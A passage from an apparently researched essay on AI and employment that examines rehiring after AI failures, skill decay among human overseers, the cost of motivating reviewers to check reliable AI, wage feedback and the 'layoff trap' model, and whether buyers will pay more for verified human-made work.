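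The "nearly 20%" in the headline on Hong's article is a share of everyone surveyed, but the headline presents it as the share of workers replaced by AI whom employers are asking back. The figure also leaves out people who lost a job and haven't found another, because SHL surveyed only people in work.

Surveys by Robert Half and Orgvue both found that about a third of organisations that cut jobs for AI brought some back, but AI failures didn't cause all of this rehiring. In Robert Half's survey, 39% of the managers who had reinstated roles cited increased business demand, about as many as cited an unexpected need for human oversight. Orgvue attributes 74% of workforce reductions to economic conditions and restructuring, and most of the HR leaders it surveyed said that companies use AI to justify broader changes. A company that blames AI for cuts it made because sales were weak may rehire when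 sales recover, even if the AI works as intended.

The amount of rehiring also depends on how many companies cut staff because of AI. Gartner (2026), an advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI. It predicts that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027. If that held for the leaders surveyed, about 10% of them would rehire and another 10% would have made cuts without rehiring. A company could also count as rehiring if it brought back only one in twenty of the agents it had cut.

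In September, Gartner (2026) made a more useful prediction, about workers rather than companies. It expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the workers they laid off because AI replaced them. If so, the jobs of the other 70% would stay automated or disappear for other reasons.

Poor results from AI may not lead a company to reconsider its job cuts. In a survey of 350 executives published in May, Gartner (2026) found that about 80% of organisations testing or using autonomous systems had cut staff. The rate was nearly the same whether the systems had brought high or poor returns. The survey doesn't show what the companies with poor returns did next, but it suggests that many companies cut staff without much regard to how well the AI works.

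### Jobs that nobody lost

If a company replaces workers with AI by hiring fewer people rather than laying anyone off, it has no layoffs to reverse when the AI fails. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studied how GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, affected staffing, using the timing of companies' contract reviews to isolate its effect. A year after their reviews, companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than companies still awaiting theirs, but the number of people leaving had not meaningfully changed. The companies also advertised fewer technical jobs, and hiring fell mainly among junior workers in coding-heavy roles.

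This is stronger evidence than the vendors' surveys because it compares what companies did instead of asking what they remember. It also shows how the loop can fail without anyone hiding a mistake. The 45 people at the Commonwealth Bank knew which jobs they stood to lose, but people who would have been hired as junior programmers don't know it, so they don't complain. If the AI later disappoints, the company can still hire, but it may have fewer experienced people to choose from because it trained fewer beginners.

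### Whether restored jobs last

Jobs that come back may differ from the ones that were cut. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester, another advisory firm, expects employers to quietly reverse half of AI layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages. Gartner, by contrast, expects rehiring to cost significantly more. Both could be right about different workers. An engineer who knows why a car part keeps failing can ask for a raise, while a call-centre worker's old job may move to another country or, as at Klarna, be offered to customers as spare-time work.

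A better model could then remove the reason for the job. Suppose AI errors cost a company $20,000 a month, and a worker who would prevent them all costs $6,000 a month plus $30,000 to recruit and train. If the AI's errors halve every six months, the worker is worth keeping for about ten months and saves the company roughly $59,000 after wages, which more than covers recruiting and training. If they halve every three months, the worker is worth keeping for only about five months and saves about $29,000, so the company would lose less by accepting the errors. Faster progress therefore shortens the return of human workers and can prevent it.

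This calculation leaves out mistakes that a better model wouldn't fix. Bussewitz quotes Forrester analyst Betsy Summers, who says companies often overlook work outside the job description, such as building trust within a team. Many also have poor records of how their staff do things. A more capable model may still lack information that nobody wrote down, though companies could ask returning experts to record it.

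The experts may also have lost their skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who can take over when AI fails. Their skill grows when they work on cases that the AI gets wrong, and fades when they leave cases to the AI. To keep it constant, people must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much skill a person gains from a case the AI gets wrong, and γ is how much skill a person loses by leaving a case to the AI. The more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases people must handle to stay able to replace it. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 33% when the AI fails 20% of the time, 67% when it fails 5% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. In the model, radiologists must handle more than nine cases in ten.

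That result depends on people learning almost nothing when the AI is right. The paper also considers a version in which checking correct answers builds some skill. If each check taught a fifth as much as an AI error, the necessary share at a 1% failure rate would fall from 91% to about 32%. Hospitals and companies could therefore preserve skills with a much smaller share if their staff really checked the AI's work.

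### Paying people to pay attention

In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to check AI's work carefully becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer usually can't see how hard someone is checking, so it rewards correct results. But if the AI is nearly always right, a worker who approves everything gets almost the same reward as one who checks.

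Suppose a worker would want $1 for the effort of checking an AI's answer carefully, and checking catches 80% of AI errors. The employer pays a bonus whenever the final answer is correct. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by only four percentage points (0.05 × 0.80), so the bonus has to be at least $25 to make checking worthwhile.

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus that motivates checking |
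|---|---|
| 5% | $25 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 |

The employer would pay this bonus on nearly every task, including the many that the AI got right. If each error does $1,000 of harm, as in the earlier liability example, the bonus is worth paying only while the AI's error rate is above about 4%. The earlier comparison of careful review with quick sign-off assumed that a reviewer paid for 12 minutes would spend all 12 reviewing. If Bastani and Cachon are right, careful review may cost more than the reviewer's hourly wages, and companies may give it up sooner.

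Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects any payment scheme based only on accuracy, including random spot checks. The necessary payment may grow more slowly under more complicated schemes, but it still has no upper limit. Their proof assumes that workers respond only to money and effort, and that an employer can't fine them. Real costs are probably lower, because a nurse checking drug doses may care about the patient, and a manager can notice someone who approves 200 decisions an hour. People may also misjudge how capable the AI is, which *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines. A reviewer who overrates the AI might check less than the pay would justify.

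Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the work and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. In their example, if 5% of tasks contained a planted error, a $25 bonus for each would make checking worthwhile. The bonuses would cost an average of $1 per task, however reliable the AI was. Not counting the cost of planting the errors, checking would pay for itself until the AI's own error rate fell to about 0.13%. But the employer has to know the right answers to the tasks with planted errors, and workers mustn't be able to recognise those tasks. That seems feasible for invoices or X-rays, and much harder for a ministry's economic forecasts.

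According to Knowledge at Wharton, companies might respond to the paradox by delaying advanced AI, choosing less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures. The first two responses would slow delegation, while the third would complete it. If the AI makes errors on 0.1% of tasks and each error does $1,000 of harm, letting it work alone costs an average of $1 per task, so a cost-conscious company will probably choose that unless the rare failures are catastrophic.

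### Telling a return from a pause

Researchers could distinguish a lasting return from a pause by following the same tasks for several years at every company that automated them, including those that never laid anyone off. They would need to record

- how many hours people spend on each task, including contractors and workers abroad;
- what those people earn and how long their contracts last;
- how many beginners the company hires;
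- what happens to the restored jobs when a clearly better model becomes available.

If companies kept people after such an upgrade, the AI had probably lacked something that better models don't easily provide. If they automated the jobs again, the errors had only delayed delegation. Job titles would be a poor guide, since Gartner expects many people to return under different ones. At Taco Bell, the hours staff spend taking orders would be a better measure than the number of restaurants with voice AI, because AI hasn't replaced an employee who still corrects every second order.

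## Do falling wages stop the replacement of workers?

Companies that bring people back after an AI failure may pay them less than before. Lower pay might also keep people in work where the AI performs well, because employers save less by replacing low-paid workers. This counter-force doesn't depend on voters, courts or unhappy customers. If automation pushes wages down, it reduces the incentive to automate further, which makes this a balancing loop.

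### How automation could limit itself

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). In its model, companies can automate tasks that people do or create new tasks that need people, such as web design, which the internet created. Creating new tasks this way is called task reinstatement.

Suppose a company pays staff $30 an hour for a task that a machine could do for $25. If automation elsewhere leaves more people looking for work and the wage falls to $24, the company has no reason to buy the machine. It might also start a service that brings in $27 an hour, such as teaching older customers to use their phones, which would have lost money at the old wage.

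There are two loops here:

- Automation lowers wages (−), lower wages reduce the saving from further automation (+), and a smaller saving slows automation (+).
- Automation lowers wages (−), lower wages encourage new human tasks (−), and new human tasks reduce the machines' share of the work (−).

The first loop has one minus sign and the second has three, so both are balancing. They can operate even while pay is rising. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain in their 2018 brief of the same name that automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, which makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces.

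The result fails if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, because companies in the model then automate everything. The brief adds that new tasks are not guaranteed to appear as fast as old ones disappear. AI could also learn the new tasks. Web design gave people work for decades because no machine could do it, but a new task would employ people only briefly if AI mastered it within a month.

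### Worse at everything and still employed

Noah Smith, one of the economists who rejected the Citrini scenario, thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at every task. His argument in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* relies on comparative advantage, which means being good at something relative to the other things one could do. For example, an investor who types fast still hires a slower typist, because the investor's time is worth more when spent on investing.

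In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when used to see a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it on the patient would give up $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

This argument holds only if computing power is scarce, as Smith acknowledges. He says that good jobs are possible but not certain, and that people could suffer badly if AI competed with them for energy and land. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners stopped keeping them when the land and labour the horses needed became more valuable for other purposes.

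Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the job pays well. In the example, the AI does the work of five doctors. If its computing power costs $1,000 an hour to rent, a clinic might pay a human doctor up to $200 an hour. If the rent fell to $50, the clinic would pay no more than $10. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Smith argues that a richer society would find more valuable uses for computing power, which would keep its price up. That could happen if demand kept pace with supply.

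Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. He uses a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is productivity. In a competitive market, the wage is the value one more worker adds, or a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. If AI can do everything a person can, each new AI system adds to L. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is the share of land, which nobody can increase.

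| Change | Effect on wages |
|---|---|
| Labour grows tenfold | down 60% |
| Labour and capital both grow tenfold | down 21% |
| Both grow tenfold and productivity rises by 26% | none |

Wages therefore depend on whether productivity growth outweighs the effect of scarcity. Barnett thinks it could for many years, but not forever, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

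In a poor economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting labour shortage pushes wages back up. AI would remove that floor, since employers could replace the missing workers with machines that need only energy. Barnett's claim is only about wages, and people could still live on dividends, state payments or charity. But they would then depend on whoever controlled those payments.

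### The layoff trap

Layoffs also remove customers. The Citrini memo described this as a spiral with no natural brake. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might not slow down even if they could see the spiral coming.

Their model has N identical companies in one industry. Each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI, which costs c per task, while a worker costs w. Automation also has a set-up cost, which rises with each further task because companies start with the easiest ones. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. When they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace a share η of their pay. So each lost job reduces the industry's sales by

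λ(1 − η)w

The company that cuts the job saves w − c, but it bears only 1/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest. It starts to automate if its saving is larger than its own share of the loss, which happens when N is above

N* = λ(1 − η)w / (w − c)

In one example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set λ at 0.5, η at 0.3 and AI's cost at 30% of the wage. If the wage is $100 a day, AI costs $30 and automating a job saves $70. The industry loses $35 in sales, but if it has ten companies, the one that automated the job loses only $3.50 of that. N* is 0.5, so any industry with at least two companies will start to automate.

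How much the companies automate depends on the set-up cost. If setting up AI costs nothing for the easiest task and rises to $100 for the hardest, each of the ten companies automates 66.5% of its tasks. With a binding agreement, they would stop at 35%, where their profits would be highest. Compared with no automation, profit rises by $6.13 per task at 35% but by only $1.16 at 66.5%. With very many companies, automation reaches 70% and the gain in profit disappears.

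Holding back doesn't protect a company, because it would still lose sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it would forgo the savings from automating. So every company automates more than is best for its owners, even if they all foresee the result.

### What cheaper labour does to the trap

Lower wages weaken the incentive to automate. If the wage in the example fell from $100 to $50, the saving from automating a job would drop by 71%, from $70 to $20, while the lost sales would drop by only half, from $35 to $17.50. N* would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, which is still too low to stop two companies from automating.

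Setting N* equal to the number of companies, N, gives w = Nc / (N − 0.35), the wage at which no company automates.

| Companies | Wage at which automation stops | Fall from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $36.36 | 64% |
| 5 | $32.26 | 68% |
| 10 | $31.09 | 69% |
| 100 | $30.11 | 70% |

With many companies, wages have to fall almost to the $30 that AI costs before companies stop replacing workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution", because the jobs survive but the workers can no longer afford to buy much. Wages would also have to keep falling if AI became cheaper.

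Before that point, lower wages reduce automation but don't eliminate the excess. With ten companies, each ignores nine-tenths of the sales its automation destroys, whatever the wage. At a wage of $50, each would automate about 18% of its tasks, but a binding agreement would limit automation to 2.5%.

A partial fall in wages could save many jobs even if it doesn't stop automation completely. Suppose wages drop by 50 cents for every percentage point of tasks that the ten companies automate. The companies then settle at 45% automation and a wage of about $78. With a fixed wage, they would automate 66.5%. Total pay is also higher, at 43% of its original level instead of 34%, because many more people are working.

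Minimum wage laws may keep wages from falling far enough to stop the replacement of workers. A 64% cut would take a $25 hourly wage to about $9, which is below the legal minimum in many American states. Employers there would have to either pay a worker the minimum wage or use the machine.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income wouldn't change how much companies automate, since it raises a company's sales whether or not that company cuts jobs. A tax on each automated task could remove the excess automation, but a legislature would have to pass it. At the original wage and with ten companies, the tax would be $31.50 per task, which equals the loss each company imposes on its rivals.

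The result also depends on what displaced workers earn afterwards. If new tasks paid them more than their old jobs did, layoffs would increase sales and competing companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen soon, because workers displaced in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses.

The model covers only one industry, which is a weakness because it leaves out money that leaves the industry. That includes what companies pay for AI, although the AI companies' staff and owners will spend some of it elsewhere. As Albrecht argued against "Ghost GDP", every dollar of output is income for someone. The model is therefore better evidence that an industry can damage its own market than that automation will shrink the whole economy.

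### Whether new tasks keep up

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) combines job losses, weak demand and new tasks in one equation for labour's share of national income. The share rises as new tasks appear, and falls as AI replaces workers and as weak sales push companies to cut costs. If new tasks add 0.5 percentage points a year and AI removes 0.4, labour's share grows slowly. But if sales also fall 5% short of what companies expected, cost-cutting removes another 1.5 points a year at Chen's feedback setting of 0.3, and the share shrinks.

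Chen describes three possible outcomes. New tasks may keep up with replacement, so that labour's share holds or grows. Replacement may outpace new tasks, but with labour's share settling at a lower level. Or AI may improve so fast that the feedback dominates and labour's share falls towards zero. The faster new tasks are created, the faster the AI progress the economy can withstand.

New tasks may not appear fast enough to keep up, because people need time to train and organisations need time to adapt. In Chen's model, making AI 100 times as capable speeds up the creation of AI-related tasks only tenfold.

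The formula that should separate the stable outcome from the explosive one has a serious problem. It uses an eigenvalue, which here measures whether a small disturbance grows or dies out. A negative value means that it dies out. Chen prints

eigenvalue = −(df′ − ρ′ + βc̄)

The term df′ measures how strongly AI replaces workers, ρ′ how strongly new tasks respond to better AI, and βc̄ the feedback through spending. The value is negative when df′ + βc̄ is greater than ρ′. Under the formula, then, stronger replacement and stronger feedback make the economy more stable and new tasks make it less stable, although Chen argues the opposite in the text.

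Chen's own settings confirm the problem. With df′ at 0.12 and βc̄ at 0.255, the eigenvalue is about −0.37 however fast AI improves, so the economy would always be stable. A second formula gives a threshold for AI progress of about 0.44 a year. Chen's most extreme scenario is below that threshold, at 0.40, yet the paper presents it as explosive.

The three outcomes are still useful for thinking about the race between replacement and new tasks, but the formulas can't show where one outcome changes to another. Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with varied settings. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the range of settings Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

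### Pay and jobs in 2026

Chen notes that AI can reduce labour's share through layoffs, lower pay or jobs that companies never create. So far there is little sign of mass layoffs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, far below the 19% in SHL's survey. About 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data. This is some evidence of task reinstatement, though it doesn't show how long such jobs will last.

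Hiring of young people has changed more. Using records from America's largest payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen (not the Chen who wrote the stress test) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Their August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19%. It arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Where AI mostly helped people with their work, employment was flat or rising.

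The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts ended too. Total employment did not clearly differ between companies that used AI heavily and other companies.

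The evidence on pay matters most for this loop, and it is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies have adjusted employment rather than base pay. If so, employers are turning young people away instead of offering them less, and the wage loop has hardly started. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, find the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

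That is roughly what the wage loop would look like if it were working, but the losses fell on the lowest-paid workers. The decline was 10.7% for the bottom quarter of earners, while top earners saw no significant change. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

Older trends can look like effects of AI. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew much more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those most exposed to AI. But their wage growth had also lagged between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. With the earlier difference subtracted, the remaining effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

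Advertised salaries can mislead in the other direction. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) reports that advertised pay in AI-exposed fields has risen 46% since 2021, with experienced workers gaining most. Some of that rise could come from a change in which jobs companies advertise. If a company advertises five junior jobs at $60,000 and five senior ones at $120,000, the average is $90,000. If it drops three of the junior jobs, the average rises 14% even though neither salary has changed.

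Wages may also react late to automation. While people are still needed for some essential tasks, automating the rest can make their work more valuable. Their pay might hold up until AI can do nearly everything, and then fall quickly. In that case, falling wages would start to slow the replacement of workers only after companies had handed most of the work to AI.

### Cheap workers and bargaining power

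Workers who keep their jobs because their wages are low have little bargaining power. In the example with two companies, automation stops when the wage falls to $36.36. If the staff then went on strike and won a raise to $40, their employer would have a reason to start automating again. Workers on lower wages also pay less tax and spend less, which weakens two other kinds of pressure on states and companies.

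Workers whose jobs are hard to automate have more bargaining power. When the ten companies settle at 45% automation and a wage of $78, AI and its set-up would cost about $75 for the next task in line, so the worker who does that task has almost no room to ask for more. For the hardest task, they would cost $130. The worker who does that one could demand a large raise, and a strike by enough such workers could be very expensive for the company. She has this leverage because she is hard to replace, and she would still have it at a higher wage.

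Falling wages could delay the replacement of workers and still leave most people with less influence. They may also make this loss harder to notice, because unemployment stays low while people lose their bargaining power. A union or government that watched only the number of jobs might think it had plenty of time to act.

Even so, low-paid work has an advantage over no work because it keeps people in practice. The staff in the call-centre example lost their skills because they stopped taking calls. If lower wages kept them on the phones, they could still take over when the AI failed or when a new law required a person to answer. They would also still have their votes, and more time to use them before companies could operate without workers.

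## Will buyers pay more for human work?

Workers who accept lower pay keep their jobs by competing with machines on price. They could avoid that competition if buyers wanted human work for its own sake. A customer who wants a pot made by a person won't be satisfied with a machine's pot, however cheap and good it becomes.

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that automation would increase demand for human work. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people have money left over, and Imas expects them to spend more of it on things whose value depends on the person providing them. The resulting loop is balancing because it has one minus sign. Delegation makes AI output more abundant (+), which makes human work scarcer by comparison (+). That scarcity raises the price and status of human work (+), higher prices let more people make a living from it (+), and their work reduces AI's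 share of the total (−).

Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, which created other jobs. But if AI could do those jobs too, only buyers' preference for human work would protect them.

AI is already making software more abundant. Fortune (2026) describes research finding that AI coding agents had raised the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026, while the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell. That may mean people dislike AI-made apps, or only that the same amount of attention is spread across many more apps.

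### What a person might add

Some goods, such as signed prints and hand-thrown bowls, are worth more because of who made them. The maker is usually absent from the sale, so the buyer has to trust a label or a seller.

In therapy, nursing, teaching and hospitality, the customer may want a person's attention, and can often see whether a person is there. Imas cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The company had money at stake in that decision, but it also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so the baristas may not explain all of the benefit. Not everyone wants human contact, either. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell notes that many people prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver.

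Rules and customs reserve other roles for people. A football league fields human players, a congregation may accept only a human priest, and a country may require a human judge. These roles can stay human even if machines would do them better. Trammell points out, for example, that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. But a fixed rule doesn't get stronger as people delegate more to AI, and customs can change, especially if people grow up with machines in these roles.

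### What people say and what they pay

Surveys suggest that buyers would pay a large premium for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music when asked in the abstract. But within a minute of listening, people rated an AI song as highly as they did when the same song was labeled "human-made."

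Experiments with real money are less encouraging for human workers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026), 296 people, 180 creative professionals and a separate AI designed computer games by instructing the same AI coding agent. Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play each game instead of a basic version. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had offered more paid that price out of their earnings, so exaggerating could cost them money.

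The AI had only one attempt at each game and couldn't test it, while people had three rounds of changes. Even so, buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's. Both groups had expected their games to sell for more than the AI's, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17. The AI's advantage didn't change significantly when buyers were told who had designed each game.

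Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, separated the label's effect from that of the work's quality by giving 654 Americans the same story, written by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that an AI had. The experimenters stopped the story midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, or how long they would spend typing out text, to read the ending. The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story but not the money or time they would give up. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing, yet even in this group the label had no clear effect on what they would give up.

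The results for music are mixed. In the largest experiment in *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), 1,248 people heard pop or electronic dance songs, with or without being told about the use of AI.

| Product | When people didn't know the maker | Effect of naming AI as the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Games (Conlon and Schwardmann) | offered 6.8 cents more for AI's | AI's advantage 6.0 cents, no significant change |
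| Story (Abel and Johnson) | no comparison, since everyone read the same text | ratings 0.28 standard deviations lower, payment unchanged |
| Songs (Friedrichsen and colleagues) | slightly preferred AI's, valued both equally | lower appreciation and willingness to pay |

The first row combines all the buyers in the games experiments, so its gap is smaller than the ten cents in the first study.

Friedrichsen and colleagues found that pop listeners accounted for most of the penalty. They had found no penalty in an earlier experiment with electronic dance music. PsyPost describes another study in which listeners reported more happiness and awe from pop songs labelled as AI-generated. So an AI label can reduce demand, but not reliably, even within pop.

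These experiments may miss some of the demand for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann's "human" games relied on AI for the code, so they tested whether people value human direction, not handmade work. Abel and Johnson's readers were already halfway through the story, unlike someone choosing a book in a shop. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found a preference for human art when 102 people chose between two works, but no clear preference when 250 people rated works on a scale. Shoppers usually choose between options too, though choosing in an experiment doesn't cost anything.

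It also matters whether other people will know about the purchase. Paying 20 cents in private for the end of a story won't impress friends. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, bids for human-made art prints rose by 44% when there was only one copy, compared with 21% for AI-made prints. The Dayton researchers also found that listeners were 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music even when they enjoyed it. Buyers therefore seem more likely to pay a premium for human work that others will notice, such as a painting on a living-room wall or a band at a wedding, than for background music.

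None of these experiments tested care work. A patient may value a nurse who remembers her, and a child may value a teacher who is proud of him, but a one-minute test can't reproduce either relationship. The poor results for games and stories are therefore weak evidence about care work.

### Can buyers verify human origin?

A premium reaches human workers only if buyers can tell which work is theirs. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 people tried to tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones. The median score was 60%, only slightly better than guessing. People also tended to assume that a human had made their favourite picture. They said so 77% of the time, while other people said so of the same pictures 55% of the time. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% had chosen an AI-made favourite. Without reliable labels, some of the money meant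 for human artists would go to people selling AI pictures.

Honest authors can also lose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, points out that readers can suspect any book of being AI-generated when they can't check its origin.

Several organisations now certify that books were written by humans. Under the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, American writers sign a licence agreement and can then put a mark on their books, which readers can look up in a public database. Writers who don't belong to the guild pay $10 per title and prove their identity. The guild bars writers from using AI to write the text but lets them use it for research, brainstorming and outlining, so a certified novel could have a plot that AI suggested. Proof of identity also doesn't show how the writer produced the book. A British start-up, Books by People, examines more of the process.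 According to Publishers Weekly (2025), it certifies publishers after human evaluation, text analysis and a review of their editorial process.

Claims that music is human-made are also hard to check. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) calls for a neutral standard and for distributors to enforce disclosure. Its follow-up, *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), suggests independent certification because artists' own declarations aren't enough. Legally required labels may not solve the problem, because the EU's AI Act, as Friedrichsen and colleagues note, lets musicians use AI for lyrics or backing tracks without a label if a person keeps final oversight.

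Competing marks could confuse buyers further. VerifiedHuman calls itself "the global standard for human-made creative work", while Proudly Human has the "only globally recognizable symbol", according to a press release carried by AAP. So far the schemes have let honest creators make a public promise, but it is unclear whether the marks increase sales.

Food can sell for more when it carries a label about how it was produced. Lusk (2026), in *Price premiums for meat products with sustainability labels*, collected meat prices from stores in 48 American states and found consistent premiums for organic and grass-fed beef, pork and chicken. Some of the premium may only cover higher costs. Human authorship is also harder to check than farming methods, because an inspector can visit a farm, but a novelist can paste in an AI-written paragraph without leaving any trace in the printed book.

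### How much income the premium could provide

Suppose AI does all other work, and buyers spend 10% of their income on human-made goods and services. If workers receive 60% of that money, with the rest going on materials, rent and profits, labour gets 6% of total income. Labour's share of income in the United States today is about 60%.

The assumed 60% share for workers may be slightly high. Trammell reports that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and that wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Wages are therefore at most about 55% of the sector's output.

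The share of spending that goes to human work could rise, however, as other goods get cheaper. Suppose a household spends $10 of every $100 on human work and $90 on everything else. If the price of everything else falls by 90%, the household can buy the same goods for $9 and has $81 left.

| What the household does with the $81 | Share spent on human work | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
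| Buys more machine-made goods | 10% | 6% |
| Spends half on human work | 50.5% | 30% |
| Spends all of it on human work | 91% | 55% |

Trammell gives a formula in which human work eventually takes nearly all spending, even though people don't value it especially highly:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices fall accordingly. If L stays at 1, human work receives 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

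Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the formula assumes that nobody invents anything new to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. AI could keep inventing new goods, and people could spend the money they save on those instead of on human work. Human work also takes time to enjoy. If a machine offered far more absorbing entertainment, many people might not go to a play even if the tickets were free.

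Imas replies that richer people already favour human services. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Care, teaching, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor households today leaves out the effect of new goods. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet they still spend almost none of their income on human performers.

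Trammell's argument seems stronger for entertainment than for care, since a new gadget is a poor substitute for someone who looks after a sick parent. But many of those 50 million people have jobs because machines can't yet do the work, so the figure doesn't show how many customers would insist on a person. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial.

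### A living without leverage

If total income grew tenfold, workers' 6% share would equal 60% of today's income, so as a group they would earn as much as they do now. But Trammell raises the possibility that stars would take most of it.

Good pay wouldn't give these workers much power over firms or states. Factories, data centres and tax offices could keep running even if every potter, singer and waiter went on strike.

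The workers would also depend on other people's incomes. If they too spent 10% of their pay on human work, and 60% of that reached other workers, each dollar of wages would create only six cents of further wages, so they couldn't support one another by buying each other's work. Most of the money would have to come from owners of capital or from state payments, and a singer who relied on a few rich patrons might hesitate to criticise them.

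Imas acknowledges that demand could collapse if displaced workers had no money and the owners already had everything they wanted. But Imas argues that people never get enough status, because it depends on having what others lack. The desire for status could keep the owners buying human work, though Trammell notes that they can also compete for it by owning companies, sports teams or more wealth.

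Some roles reserved for people do carry power. A judge can rule against the government, a juror can acquit, and a soldier can refuse an order. This power doesn't depend on customers being willing to pay extra for a human. These roles preserve human influence only while the people in them make the decisions themselves instead of signing whatever an AI drafts.

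## Do energy, computing power and capital limit the loop?

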